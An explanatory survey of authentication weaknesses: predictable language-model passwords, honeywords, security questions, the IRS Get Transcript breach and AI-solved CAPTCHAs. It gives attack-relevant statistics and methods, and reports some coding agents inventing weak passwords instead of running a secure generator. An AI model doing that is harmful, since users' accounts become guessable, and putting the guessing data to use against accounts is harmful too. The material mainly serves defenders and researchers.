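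Language models are trained to give likely continuations, but a good password is hard to predict. Making the model's choices more random did not help much. At the highest randomness setting that Anthropic allows, two of ten passwords were still the same, and at the lowest all ten were. Li and colleagues avoided this problem when they had language models write passphrases by calculating the probability of every phrase and discarding the weak ones, which people who ask a chatbot for a password don't do.

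GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials in published code, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, collecting 200 passwords from each of 40 models made by 11 companies. Only 35% of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords were distinct, the lowest share of any model. OpenAI's GPT-5 models never repeated a password, but their passwords also followed strong patterns. Some fragments appeared in passwords from several companies' models.

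The patterns were regular enough for simple statistical programs to recognise. Given a password written by a language model, the programs correctly identified the company behind the model 65% of the time. GitGuardian then ran them on 34 million passwords that people had published on the code-sharing site GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. They classified about 28,000, or fewer than one in a thousand, as written by language models. GitGuardian concluded that the problem was real but not widespread. It had set the threshold high to avoid false matches, so the true number could be larger. Also, passwords in published code may not be typical of passwords in general.

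Coding agents, programs that write and run software on a user's behalf, may have chosen many of these passwords without being asked for one. They need passwords when they set up databases and other services. Irregular found that some agents made up the password themselves even though they could have run a proper random generator. A developer who doesn't read the agent's code might never notice. Newer versions of Anthropic's and Google's agents usually used a generator when asked to "generate" a password but often didn't when asked to "suggest" one.

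A password can be insecure even when a model writes a program to choose it. In 2024, a researcher at the security firm Trail of Bits asked ChatGPT and Claude for such a program, and both used Python's ordinary random-number function, which is not meant for secrets. The firm's *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster* (2024) warns that the resulting passwords look random but are not secure. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models that could run code to make random choices also used the ordinary function.

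Nobody appears to have published a test showing that newer models have fixed the problem. Irregular advises replacing any password that a language model may have written, and using technical controls rather than written instructions to make agents use a secure generator.

### Decoy passwords

A site can also use predictable-looking passwords as decoys against a thief. In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed that a site store 19 decoys, or honeywords, beside each user's real password. The site hashes all 20 and never shows the user the decoys. A thief who steals the file and cracks all 20 hashes still has to work out which password is real, and logging in with a decoy sets off an alarm.

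The site must store which of a user's 20 passwords is real somewhere other than the password file, where a thief could find it. Juels and Rivest put this information on a separate, heavily protected computer called a honeychecker, which stores only a number from 1 to 20 for each user. When someone logs in, the main server finds which of the 20 hashes matches and sends its position to the honeychecker, which compares it with the stored number. A thief who breaks into the honeychecker alone gets a list of positions and no passwords. If the thief has both files, users are no worse off than they would be without honeywords.

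Juels and Rivest call a set of decoys perfectly flat if the thief can do no better than pick at random. With 20 passwords per account, the thief has a 5% chance of choosing correctly and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. The chance of getting into two accounts without an alarm is one in 400. They argue that even much worse decoys would be useful, since a thief who wants many accounts will eventually pick a decoy.

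The simplest way to make decoys is to change part of the real password at random, such as its last few characters. *A Security Analysis of Honeywords* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) tested four of the methods that Juels and Rivest had suggested on 104 million leaked passwords. All four failed badly, as a program with data on which passwords are popular picked the real one on its first try 29–33% of the time. The success rate rose to 34–49% with better models of how people choose passwords, and to 57–68% with personal details such as the user's name and birthday.

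People do not choose password endings at random. If a user's password is "john1981", randomly changing the ending might produce the decoy "john4263", and a thief who knows that the user is called John and was born in 1981 can tell which is real. Wang and colleagues found that between 13% and 51% of users, depending on the group, had put such personal information in their passwords.

How much this matters depends on when a site acts on the alarm. If a single decoy login locked everyone out, a vandal could shut down the site by triggering one deliberately. Wang and colleagues assumed a site-wide limit of 10,000 decoy logins. If a thief makes one attempt per account, a 5% success rate opens about 530 accounts before the decoy logins reach that limit and reveal the theft. A 68% success rate opens about 21,000.

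Language models should make better decoys, because they can imitate the way people choose passwords. In *Targeted Honeyword Generation with Language Models*, Yu and Vargas Martin (2022) had GPT-3 write decoys that kept the personal details in the real password. In a small experiment, people who knew the username found it extremely difficult to pick out the real password. But they found it just as difficult when the decoys were made by simple changes to the password, and Wang and colleagues' programs had already defeated that kind of method. A thief would use a program, so a test on people shows little about whether the decoys would work.

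*MAYA* offers some support for using language models here. It measured how closely each program's output resembled real passwords, on a scale where 0% is as close as one set of real passwords is to another and 100% is as far away as random strings. By this measure, FLA, the best program for attacking passwords, was worse at imitating them than PassGPT, scoring 38.5% against 2.4%.

Better language models also help the thief judge which of 20 passwords a person chose and which are decoys. Decoys work only if the site's program predicts the user's choices as well as the thief's does, and the thief often knows more about the user. In *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, Huang, Bauer and Reiter (2023) considered a thief who already has the same users' passwords from other sites. They found that, for passwords people had chosen, no existing method of generating decoys kept both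 false alarms and undetected break-ins close to their ideal levels.

A random password from a password manager stands out among decoys that look like human choices, so the decoys have to come from the same generator that the manager uses. The site must work out which generator that is from one password, while a thief who has several of the user's passwords has more evidence. This problem is less serious because a thief cannot crack the hash of a long random password anyway.

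Honeywords seem to be rare in practice. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) was still proposing ways to build them into common login software. It also called for a comparison of methods for making decoys, possibly including language models.

### Random generation and passkeys

A password manager removes the guesser's advantage by choosing passwords at random and storing them for the user. If each character is drawn from a set of 70, it adds log₂ 70, or about 6.13, bits of entropy. At ten billion guesses a second, an attacker could try every eight-character password in 16 hours. Trying every 12-character password would take about 44,000 years, and every 16-character password about a trillion years. The manager can also give each site a different password, so a password leaked from one site does not work on the others.

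The user still needs one secret to unlock the manager. A randomly drawn passphrase works well because a thief with a copy of the encrypted passwords can try to guess the secret offline. Thieves took such copies from the password manager LastPass in 2022.

Passkeys do away with the shared secret. When a user registers, their phone, computer or password manager creates a pair of mathematically linked keys for that site, keeps the private key and sends the public one to the site. To log in, the user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The site sends a random message, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

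A thief who steals the site's file gets only public keys, and today's computers cannot feasibly work out a private key from a public one. The keys contain no words or phrases to predict, so language models do not help. The device also ties each passkey to one web address, so a fake site cannot trick the user into handing it over.

Passwords remain the most common way to log in, and many sites that accept passkeys keep a password as a fallback. A user who loses every device that holds a passkey needs another way into the account. An attacker can attack that recovery method instead, and it may be much easier to guess than a passkey.

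## Security questions for account recovery

For many years, people who forgot a password usually got back into the account by answering a security question. When they opened the account, they picked a question such as "What was your first pet's name?" and registered an answer. Anyone who later claimed to have forgotten the password was shown the question and could set a new password by answering it correctly. The method was attractive because users already knew the answer and had nothing extra to memorise.

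Security questions depended on two assumptions that sites rarely stated. One was that answers varied enough between people that an attacker could not get in by trying popular ones. The other was that outsiders did not know the answers. If either was wrong, even a very strong password gave little protection, because an attacker could reset the password.

### Estimates from lists of names

In *What's in a Name?* (2010), Bonneau, Just and Matthews tested the first assumption without seeing any real answers. Most questions ask for a name. In an earlier collection of about 500 questions written by users, 34% asked for the name of a person, 20% a place and 15% a pet. The researchers therefore gathered lists of names from government registers, city pet licences and 269 million public Facebook profiles, and calculated how well an attacker with three guesses per account would do. The last column below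 converts some of their results into a share of accounts.

| Answer | Most common | Shannon entropy (bits) | Effective bits at three guesses | Share opened by three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean surname | Kim | 4.6 | 2.7 | 46% |
| UK city | London | 8.5 | 4.4 | 14% |
| Los Angeles pet's name | Lucky | 11.7 | 6.5 | 3.3% |
| US surname | Smith | 14.9 | 7.2 | 2.0% |
| Full name on Facebook | John Smith | 25.2 | 14.0 | 0.02% |

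Only full names and primary schools provided much more than 8 bits of security. For typical questions, an attacker could expect to break into about one account in 80. Guessing was also about twice as efficient if the attacker knew a person's ethnic background, because first names and surnames tend to be correlated.

The researchers considered a defence in which a site randomly refuses some popular answers and asks the user a different question. Refusing 10% of all surnames this way would add 3.6 bits of protection against three guesses. But the refusals would fall almost entirely on people with common names, and the site would refuse "Smith" 94% of the time.

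### Google's study of real answers

Five years later, *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) reported on hundreds of millions of answers that Google's users had actually given. It also used data on about 11 million attempts to recover an account, all from 2013, according to the slides that Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues showed with the paper.

With one guess, an attacker would have matched the favourite food of 19.7% of English-speaking users. The guess was "pizza", as Bursztein and Caron (2015) explained in *New Research*, a post on Google's security blog. In effective bits, the question was worth

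log₂ (1 / 0.197) ≈ 2.3,

about the same as a secret drawn at random from five possibilities. In Bonneau's Yahoo data, the most common password belonged to 1.08% of users, so a single guess at this question would open about 18 times as many accounts as a single guess at a password.

Other languages and questions gave similar results. With ten guesses, an attacker could find the favourite food of 43% of Korean speakers and the city of birth of 39%, the first teacher's name for nearly 24% of Arabic speakers, and the father's middle name for 21% of Spanish speakers. These success rates correspond to between 4.5 and 5.6 effective bits.

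An attacker could have found the popular answers without Google's data. The researchers asked 1,000 people on a crowdsourcing site for their favourite food and their father's middle name. According to a 2016 blog summary of *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, this took less than a day and cost $100, and the resulting list worked very well for guessing.

The percentages measure the strength of the questions alone, not the share of Google accounts that a stranger could have taken over. Google limited the number of attempts and required more than a correct answer as proof of ownership. Some other sites relied on the questions much more heavily.

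### Why false answers were easier to guess

Some security questions were easier to guess than they should have been. Each frequent flyer number belongs to one person, so a guess should almost never be right, but a single guess would have matched the answers of 4.2% of English-speaking users.

The reason is that many users had made up their answers. In a survey, 37% of the people who admitted doing so said they wanted the answer to be harder to guess. Another 15% wanted it to be easier to remember, according to PLANADVISER's *Secret Questions Can Be Easy to Break*. Google's blog post gives the 37% as a share of all users, but according to the paper's abstract, it covers only those who admitted to false answers.

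People who make up answers often make up the same ones. A real frequent flyer number is unique, so guessing it opens at most one account, while a popular invention opens the account of everyone who chose it. If 4.2% of users share an answer, the question is worth only

log₂ (1 / 0.042) ≈ 4.6

effective bits against one guess, however varied the other answers are. The effect was large enough to make security questions as a whole weaker than the spread of surnames in the population would suggest. Users were also much worse at remembering false answers than true ones.

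A false answer that a password manager generates at random does not have this weakness. However, the user has to store it in the password manager, and someone who can still open the manager is unlikely to need the recovery question.

### Forgotten answers

Sites accepted the security risk partly because they expected users to remember the answers. About 40% of Google's English-speaking users in the US could not recall them when they needed to. More than 80% of these users could enter a code sent by text message, and nearly 75% could enter one sent by email. French users did worse with questions, succeeding only 44% of the time.

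The questions whose answers were hardest to guess were also the hardest for users to answer. English speakers in the US correctly gave their father's middle name 76% of the time and their first phone number 55% of the time, but their library card number only 22% of the time and their frequent flyer number 9%. Users' recall of their favourite food fell from 74% after a month to 53% after three months and 47% after a year, according to Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea*.

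Asking two questions instead of one makes guessing harder but also locks out more of the real owners. Bursztein and Caron examined the two questions that users found easiest, city of birth and father's middle name. An attacker with ten guesses had a 6.9% chance of guessing the city, a 14.6% chance of guessing the middle name, and a 1% chance of guessing both. Users could answer both only 59% of the time.

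Both combined figures treat the two answers as unrelated, so the attacker's real chance is probably somewhat higher.

### Friends, relatives and public figures

The second assumption, that outsiders do not know the answers, had already failed a test at Microsoft. In *It's no secret*, Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009) studied the questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo used for their email services. Participants answered the questions, and then people who knew them tried to guess their answers.

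*Are Your "Secret Questions" Too Easily Answered?* reports a study of 130 people in which acquaintances whom participants would have trusted with their email passwords guessed 28% of the answers to their security questions. Acquaintances they would not have trusted guessed 17%. The 17% is only a rough estimate because it comes from a smaller group, the acquaintances of 32 email users, according to a Science 2.0 post that quotes New Scientist.

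Strangers would not have done much worse, since five guesses based on the other participants' most popular answers would have matched 13% of the answers, or about 5.3 effective bits. Schechter and colleagues attributed part of this to the participants living in the same area, which would make their answers about places more alike. According to CIO Australia's report on the study, the researchers suggested dropping any question that five such guesses could answer more than 10% of the time, such as "What is your favorite town?" Participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months.

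Attackers can also find answers in public records. Bonneau, Just and Matthews cite a 2005 study that found at least 30% of Texans' mothers' maiden names could be worked out from birth and marriage records.

In the best-known targeted case, an intruder got into Sarah Palin's Yahoo email account through its security questions in 2008, while she was running for US vice-president. According to the Google researchers' slides, the two questions asked for her date of birth and where she had met her husband. Newspaper profiles of candidates routinely include such details. Attackers also used security questions to break into the accounts of senior executives at Twitter.

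### Why NIST withdrew the questions

NIST's digital identity guidelines accepted registered questions as a way to prove identity until 2017. NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers* explains that the questions often rely on information that is "private but not secret". People don't usually announce their mother's maiden name, for example, but relatives and old friends know it and government offices have it on record. NIST has also pointed out that many questions have few possible answers.

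Users can choose a different password for each site, but those who answer security questions truthfully must give the same first school to every site that asks. If one site leaks the answer, it is no longer safe on any of them, and the user cannot change where they went to school.

The answers are also hard to store safely. Hashes suit passwords because even a slightly different input gives a completely different result. Someone who registered "Central High" may later type "Central High School" or "Central HS", and a site that stored only the hash could not recognize these as close matches. Many sites therefore kept the answers unhashed, so a thief who stole the file could read them without guessing.

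The current version of the guidelines, *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), took effect in final form on 31 July 2025. It forbids services from prompting users to set up security questions when they choose a password, and from offering password hints that someone who has not logged in can see. NIST had earlier banned hints partly because sites might use them to reintroduce security questions under another name.

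For recovery, NIST provides for codes that the service issues to the user, so they don't depend on what a person is likely to say. Saved codes, which users can print out and keep, must come from an approved random generator and have at least six digits. A random six-digit code has about 20 bits of strength, so ten guesses would succeed one time in 100,000. Codes sent by text message can be intercepted if an attacker persuades a phone company to move the user's number to another device. NIST therefore restricts the use of text messages for logging in and requires services to offer an alternative.

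### What language models change

No published study appears to measure how well language models answer other people's security questions. Simple statistics were enough to defeat these questions years before language models were any good. The Google researchers came close to the best order of guesses with a $100 survey, so a model can add little to an attack on many accounts at once.

The main obstacle to targeted attacks has been the work of researching each person. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues argue that criminals have had to choose between attacking many people in the same way and studying a few closely, and that language models could let them do both. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) makes a similar point about personal details in public posts, which were once too expensive to collect on a large scale.

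The nearest evidence comes from stolen-data experiments, not tests of security questions. Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords and other sensitive details. The models found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional search tool. Over 95% of what they reported was correct, compared with just under 70% for the tool. Searching the whole collection with the cheapest suitable models cost between $60 and $100, which shows that searching large amounts of text for personal facts has become cheap. An estimate for security questions would also require data on how often a person's public writing contains answers such as the name of their first pet, which the experiment did not measure.

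Defenders could also use language models. *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) proposes using a model to generate questions from a user's profile or recent account activity and to compare replies by meaning, so that "Central HS" would match "Central High". Looser matching also accepts more wrong answers, so the system adds questions when it relaxes its standard. Questions about recent activity should be harder for outsiders to research than questions about childhood, and they change over time. But the model needs the facts in readable form, so the proposal does not solve the storage problem, and a friend or relative may still know the answers.

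### Where sites still use them

Most large websites have dropped security questions. According to *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2024), a 2023 study of more than 100 sites in industries with many data breaches found that nearly all avoided such questions.

Universities have been slower to change. Apthorpe and colleagues read the published login policies of 135 colleges and universities in the US and Canada, and updated their results in May 2025. They found that 26% required security questions for everyone, 4% required them for some people and 11% recommended them. Among leading US public universities, 55% required them. Most institutions that required them gave no advice on which questions or answers were safer.

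These figures describe written policies, which may not match what the login systems do. Apthorpe and colleagues emailed 100 of the institutions to check and received four useful replies, all of which agreed with their findings. The sample also came from the top of national rankings, and they expect compliance to be worse at less prestigious institutions with smaller budgets.

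## Identity checks built on personal records

Unlike security questions, some identity checks do not require the organisation to collect answers in advance. When someone applies for an account online, the organisation asks a credit reporting agency such as Equifax for a short quiz about the person the applicant claims to be. The questions come from that person's credit file and public records and are usually multiple choice. For example, the applicant may have to pick the person's car payment from five amounts, or a street where the person used to live from a list of five. The industry calls these "out-of-wallet" questions because a thief would not find the answers in a stolen wallet.

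The quiz relies on the assumption that "only the true owner of the identity would know the answers", in the words of a Government Accountability Office report quoted by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2019). A landlord might know one answer and a former spouse several, but hardly anyone except the owner would know them all.

Guessing blindly is not very effective. Suppose that a quiz has five questions with five options each, and that four right answers are enough to pass. A person who picks at random passes with probability

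5 × (1/5)⁴ × (4/5) + (1/5)⁵ ≈ 0.0067,

or about one time in 149. That is 7.2 effective bits, which is tolerable if the service allows only a try or two per person. But someone who has a copy of the record doesn't need to guess.

### The break-in at Get Transcript

In January 2014 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, opened Get Transcript, a web service that let taxpayers download their past tax records in minutes instead of waiting about a week for the post. *Written Testimony of Commissioner Koskinen on Unauthorized Attempts to Access Taxpayer Data* (2015) describes its identity check. Users gave an email address and personal details that included their Social Security number, date of birth, tax filing status and home address. The system emailed them a code to type in. They then answered several out-of-wallet questions, such as the amount of their monthly mortgage payment.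 Koskinen said such questions were standard in the financial industry.

On 14 May 2015, IRS security staff noticed a large number of undeliverable confirmation emails. They first suspected an attempt to overload the site, but within days they found that somebody was impersonating taxpayers in bulk, and the IRS closed its online transcript service on 21 May. The thieves had passed the identity check using personal data from breaches elsewhere, without breaking into the agency's main computers. Their requests had been hard to spot among the 23 million transcripts that taxpayers obtained during that filing season.

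The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, published figures for each step in *The Internal Revenue Service Did Not Identify and Assist All Individuals* (2016). The first group of victims that the IRS identified had 224,688 taxpayers. The thieves entered the personal details correctly for 151,943 of them, and then answered the questions correctly for 124,870, or 82%. If they needed only one attempt for each taxpayer, the questions provided

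log₂ (1 / 0.82) ≈ 0.3

effective bits of protection against someone who already had the personal details. Repeated attempts would raise the figure somewhat.

### How the count grew

The IRS (2015) first announced that thieves had got into about 100,000 accounts. The IRS (2016) later gave that first count as 114,000 and listed two increases.

| Date of IRS count | Accounts possibly accessed | Accounts targeted without success |
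|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 114,000 | 111,000 |
| August 2015 | 220,000 more | 170,000 more |
| February 2016 | 390,000 more | 295,000 more |
| Total | 724,000 | 576,000 |

The IRS had started from suspicious email domains and then followed the addresses that had targeted the same accounts. The last increase came after TIGTA searched the service's logs back to its launch. It mainly looked for email addresses used to try to open ten or more different accounts. This search alone found about 610,000 accounts the IRS had missed. Twenty-eight of the addresses had each been used on more than 1,000 accounts.

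IRS officials said they had not treated the use of one address for several people as suspicious because one unusual feature is rarely enough to tell theft from legitimate use. A family or a tax preparer might use an address this way, so the total of 724,000 probably includes some innocent cases. However, 28% of the taxpayers that TIGTA added were already on record as victims of identity theft, though some of those thefts may have been unrelated to Get Transcript.

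The thieves seem to have wanted the transcripts mainly to make false tax returns look convincing. By September 2016 the IRS had linked about 252,400 potentially fraudulent returns to the incident, according to TIGTA's *Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen Electronic Authentication Process Controls* (2016). The IRS had stopped most of them but paid $490 million in refunds on 63,000.

### What the inspectors concluded

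TIGTA found that the IRS had required only single-factor authentication because it rated the risk of impersonation as low when it designed the service. An authentication factor is something the user knows, something the user has, or something the user is, such as a fingerprint. The personal details and the quiz both tested what the user knew. *After Transcript Hack, IRS Still Evaluates Stronger Sign-On Measures* (Nextgov, 2015) reported the inspectors' conclusion that the steps in the check did not amount to multifactor authentication. The emailed code added little, because the system sent it to whatever address the applicant typed in. TIGTA also found that the process did not meet NIST's standards even for single-factor authentication.

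The inspectors were just as critical of the monitoring. In July 2014, ten months before the IRS noticed anything, one user tried the check 902 times in 24 hours and eventually passed. Some requests arrived faster than a person could have typed them. The IRS had logged all this, but the staff responsible for the logs had only a spreadsheet program to analyse them, and it could not hold the millions of entries. A limit on attempts would have stopped the most persistent intruder, but not a thief who had the right answers the first time.

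At a Senate Finance Committee hearing (transcript published as *Internal Revenue Service Data Theft Affecting Taxpayer Information*, 2016), Koskinen and the inspector general, J. Russell George, agreed on why the questions had failed. George said that data breaches and the growing amount of personal information on the internet had weakened checks of this kind. Koskinen called the quiz a perfectly good mechanism that was "being overtaken by events". George thought the attack would have been much harder if the IRS had followed all of TIGTA's earlier security advice, but Koskinen replied that the recent recommendations had concerned the agency's main database, not the website's identity check.

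### How often customers fail and fraudsters pass

The questions also kept out some legitimate users. The IRS estimated that about 22% of legitimate taxpayers could not get through all the steps of Get Transcript's check. Thieves with stolen data got through all the steps 56% of the time in the first group, so a legitimate taxpayer was only about 1.4 times as likely to pass as a thief.

Most other published measurements come from companies that sell a competing product. Pindrop, which sells voice authentication, reported in 2022 that fraudsters passed knowledge-based checks 92% of the time at one national contact centre, while genuine customers passed 46% of the time. If those numbers are right, a caller who passed was more likely to be a fraudster than one who failed. The company studied two national contact centres over three months, according to Biometric Update's *KBA twice as helpful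 to bad actors as customers*.

The 92% is probably not typical. Security Magazine reported that it came from one of three case studies, and that fraudsters passed more than 25% of the time in all three, which suggests that the lowest rate was not far above 25%. The measured pass rates may also be too high, because call centres often discover a fraud only after it has worked, and a fraudster who fails the questions can look like a forgetful customer. This should affect the IRS figures less, because the agency traced the accounts through email domains and so counted failed attempts too. Pindrop's figures may also include security questions that customers had registered themselves.

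Estimates of how often genuine customers fail vary just as widely. A Pindrop report on call-centre fraud quotes Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who put the failure rate at 10–15% on average and sometimes as high as 30%. Some of the variation must come from differences between quizzes, since a current mortgage payment is easier to remember than the lender on a car loan from eight years ago, though a fraudster with a stolen file can look up both.

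### Agencies that kept the questions

In 2017 thieves stole the credit records of well over 100 million Americans from Equifax, one of the companies that wrote the quizzes. The same year, NIST told federal agencies to stop using the questions for sensitive services. The GAO then examined how six agencies checked identity online, in a review that ran from November 2017 to May 2019. It found that four were still using them, as SC Magazine reported:

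| Agency | Position in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) | Used the questions, with no plan to stop |
| Social Security Administration | Used the questions, planned to reduce or end them |
| Postal Service | Used the questions, planned to reduce or end them |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Used the questions, with other methods as a supplement |
| Internal Revenue Service | Had replaced them for Get Transcript |
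| General Services Administration | Had replaced them for Login.gov, a shared login service |

Login.gov checked users' photos of their government IDs against outside records and sent codes to their phones. Some agencies told the GAO that such methods cost too much or were hard to implement, and HIPAA Journal reported that not everyone has a mobile device.

CMS, which runs the health insurance site Healthcare.gov, made the strongest case for keeping the questions. Its parent department rejected the GAO's recommendation, saying the alternatives were not feasible for the people it serves, according to Health Data Management. In a reply that Federal Times (2019) quoted, the department argued that the change would "create undue burden" and put up barriers to access. A person without a smartphone, a passport or a driving licence may be unable to pass a check like Login.gov's, and people who need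 public health insurance are probably more likely than most to be in that position.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the quiz is easier to get through. It requires no equipment or documents, but it requires a credit history, which many young people and recent immigrants lack, and the IRS's 22% figure shows that many people who have one still fail. Victims of identity theft also tend to be the people with the longest records. The GAO's list of alternatives included mailing a code to the applicant's home address and checking identity in person, which need no phone but are slower. When Get Transcript was offline, taxpayers who ordered a transcript by mail typically waited five to ten days.

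Stricter checks exclude more people. When the IRS reopened Get Transcript in June 2016 with multifactor authentication, it expected more than 22% of taxpayers to fail the check, and it kept a mail option for them. The GAO also partly blamed NIST, whose guidance told agencies to abandon questions based on personal records but didn't discuss the strengths and limits of the available replacements.

### NIST's current rule

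NIST's 2017 guidelines ruled out the questions only indirectly. Services could use them to verify only "fair" evidence of identity, the weakest usable kind, but the two higher levels of assurance required verifying the applicant's strongest piece of evidence. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) explains that together these rules prevented the questions from satisfying either level, although a service could still ask them as a supplement.

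The 2025 version is much simpler. In its volume on identity proofing, Temoshok and colleagues state that services "shall not" use knowledge-based verification or authentication for identity verification at any level. Verification means confirming that the evidence of identity belongs to the applicant. Services can do this by sending a code to a validated address or phone number, having the applicant log in to an existing account such as a bank's, sending a tiny payment and having the applicant report the amount, or comparing the applicant's face or another physical trait with the evidence.

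Despite the ban, a service may still ask for a name and date of birth to work out which person is applying, because this does not count as proof of identity. It may also use knowledge-based questions in its fraud management. These questions help little if fraudsters answer them better than customers do, as in Pindrop's case study, where a wrong answer suggested that the caller was genuine. The guidelines also require services to keep failed applicants from learning which of their details were correct, since a thief could otherwise use the form to check stolen data.

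For applicants who lack the right documents, the guidelines provide for "trusted referees", who are staff trained to judge unusual cases, and "applicant references", who can vouch for someone's identity or circumstances. NIST had earlier given the example of a homeless veteran without papers. In principle, this addresses much of the concern about access, but it requires trained people, and cost was one of the agencies' original objections.

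### Where the checks survive

NIST's guidelines are written for federal services, so private companies can still check identity with questions about personal records, and call centres do. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency that also sells tools for authenticating callers, reported in 2026 that 59% of US business leaders had cited an increase during 2025 in criminals using stolen personal information to pass such checks. It also reported that 78% of US data breaches in 2025 exposed full Social Security numbers. The 59% figure measures executives' beliefs rather than counted frauds, and TransUnion profits if companies look for better methods. Some US state rules for notarizing documents over video and IRS rules for electronically signing certain tax forms have also relied on quizzes drawn from personal records.

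Data breaches, rather than language models, appear to have caused the decline of identity questions based on personal records. The IRS closed Get Transcript in 2015 and NIST issued its restrictions in 2017, years before language models could write convincingly. Temoshok told PYMNTS in 2019 that NIST did not allow the questions because breaches had made the underlying information "pretty much publicly available". TransUnion's survey also concerns stolen data.

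Language models could still weaken the remaining checks. Carlini and colleagues' experiment with the Enron emails suggests that they can cheaply pick personal facts out of large amounts of ordinary text, which would help a thief who has someone's messages but not their credit file. A model adds little for a thief who has the file, which already lists the loans, lenders and addresses under the person's name.

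## CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA only has to distinguish people from programs, unlike passwords, security questions and record checks, which distinguish one person from another. A site therefore needs no secret or records to use a CAPTCHA and can show it to strangers. Sites put CAPTCHAs in front of sign-up forms, comment boxes, ticket sales and opinion surveys, where somebody with a script could otherwise act thousands of times. CAPTCHAs depend on most people being able to do some task that programs cannot, and for about ten years that task was nearly always reading.

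### The bargain of 2003

The theory of CAPTCHAs comes from *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003), by Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford. CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In Alan Turing's test, a person judges whether an unseen partner is a machine. In a CAPTCHA, the judge is a computer, which must set the questions and mark the answers itself. "Public" means that the code is open, so the security has to come from the difficulty of the task.

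Von Ahn and colleagues modelled their definition on cryptography. Cryptographers trust a code if breaking it would mean solving a mathematical problem that has defeated everyone who has tried. The 2003 paper put an AI problem in place of the mathematical one. A test counts as a CAPTCHA if it meets two conditions:

- At least a share α of people pass it with a probability greater than β.
- Any program that passes it with a probability greater than η would provide a solution to a hard AI problem.

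A problem is "hard" in this sense if no existing program solves it and AI researchers agree that writing one would be difficult.

Under this definition, either programs keep failing the test and websites can use it, or somebody writes a program that passes and thereby solves an AI problem worth solving. Von Ahn and colleagues called this a win-win situation, though the second outcome benefits AI research and leaves the website needing another test. The definition also covers only programs, so a test can meet it without stopping an attacker who pays other people to take the test.

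### From distorted letters to hidden scores

The first CAPTCHAs showed letters that a program had bent, stretched and crossed with lines. In 2005 Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft found that programs were already at least as good as people at recognising single distorted letters. Designers responded by squeezing the letters together, because programs still had trouble telling where one ended and the next began. That defence lasted until 2014, when Google reported that its system for reading house numbers in Street View photographs could read the hardest distorted text in its own CAPTCHA, the most widely used, with 99.8% accuracy. Google began moving away from distorted text that December.

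When Google was unsure whether a visitor was human, it now showed a grid of photographs and asked the visitor to pick out, say, every square with a traffic light. In 2016 a program built by researchers at Columbia University passed about 70% of these challenges. A later program passed all of them and needed no more attempts than a person, according to *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), an independent researcher's proposal for replacing CAPTCHAs.

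Other companies turned to puzzles, such as sliding a jigsaw piece into place, turning an object to face a given direction or clicking icons in order. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 a system built around a language model was solving reasoning puzzles 63.5% of the time.

Google's other response was reCAPTCHA v3, released in 2018, which shows the visitor no task. It gives each visit a score between 0.0 and 1.0 based on signals from the browser and the visitor's behaviour, and the site decides what to do with low scores. The usual threshold is 0.5. Ousat and colleagues looked for four major CAPTCHA services on the landing pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found at least one on 35,786 sites, 67% of which used reCAPTCHA v3. The true number of sites with CAPTCHAs must be higher, because most put them on sign-up and login pages.

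Scoring has held up better than puzzles against commercial services that sell CAPTCHA solutions. In Ousat and colleagues' tests, seven services succeeded 100% of the time on CAPTCHAs that set a task and 23% of the time on reCAPTCHA v3. But two earlier research projects had achieved passing scores, one 97.4% of the time and the other up to 99.6%, and some AI agents that the scoring had at first rejected later got through. Ousat and colleagues concluded that the weakness is built in, because ordinary people have to be able to supply the trusted signals without effort, so attackers can obtain them too.

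### Questions in plain language

Some smaller sites instead asked questions, such as which day comes after Monday or which word in a list is a fruit. These relied on language more directly than any other CAPTCHA, because a program had to understand the question rather than just make out distorted letters. The questions also suited blind visitors, whose software could read them aloud.

CAPTCHAs that asked written questions never fitted the 2003 definition well, because it is hard to write a program that produces an endless supply of varied questions. Site owners who wrote the questions by hand had only a few, and questions built from templates were regular enough for simple programs to answer.

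Language models have removed most of the remaining protection. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected short questions that people find easy but that at least one recent model had got wrong. Four people tried each of 315 candidate questions with only pen and paper or a blank notepad. They did worst on mathematics and rule-following (76% correct) and on reasoning and language (77%), and best on questions about pictures (84%). The 18 models showed the opposite pattern, scoring 98% on mathematics and rule-following and 83% on pictures. Logical deduction was the hardest subject for people, but the models almost always got it right. The people and the models answered different selections of questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable. That order suggests that a site making its language questions harder would exclude people before programs.

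Trick questions are a partial exception, because models sometimes give the original answer to a well-known riddle even after someone changes its key detail. These mistakes made up only 8% of the models' wrong answers.

### People and programs in 2023

In the best-known comparison of people and programs, from 2023, Andrew Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds then common on popular websites and compared their results with published figures for programs. People took 9 to 15 seconds to read distorted text and were right 50–84% of the time, depending on the type, while programs took less than a second and were right 99.8% of the time. Programs were also more accurate on picture grids.

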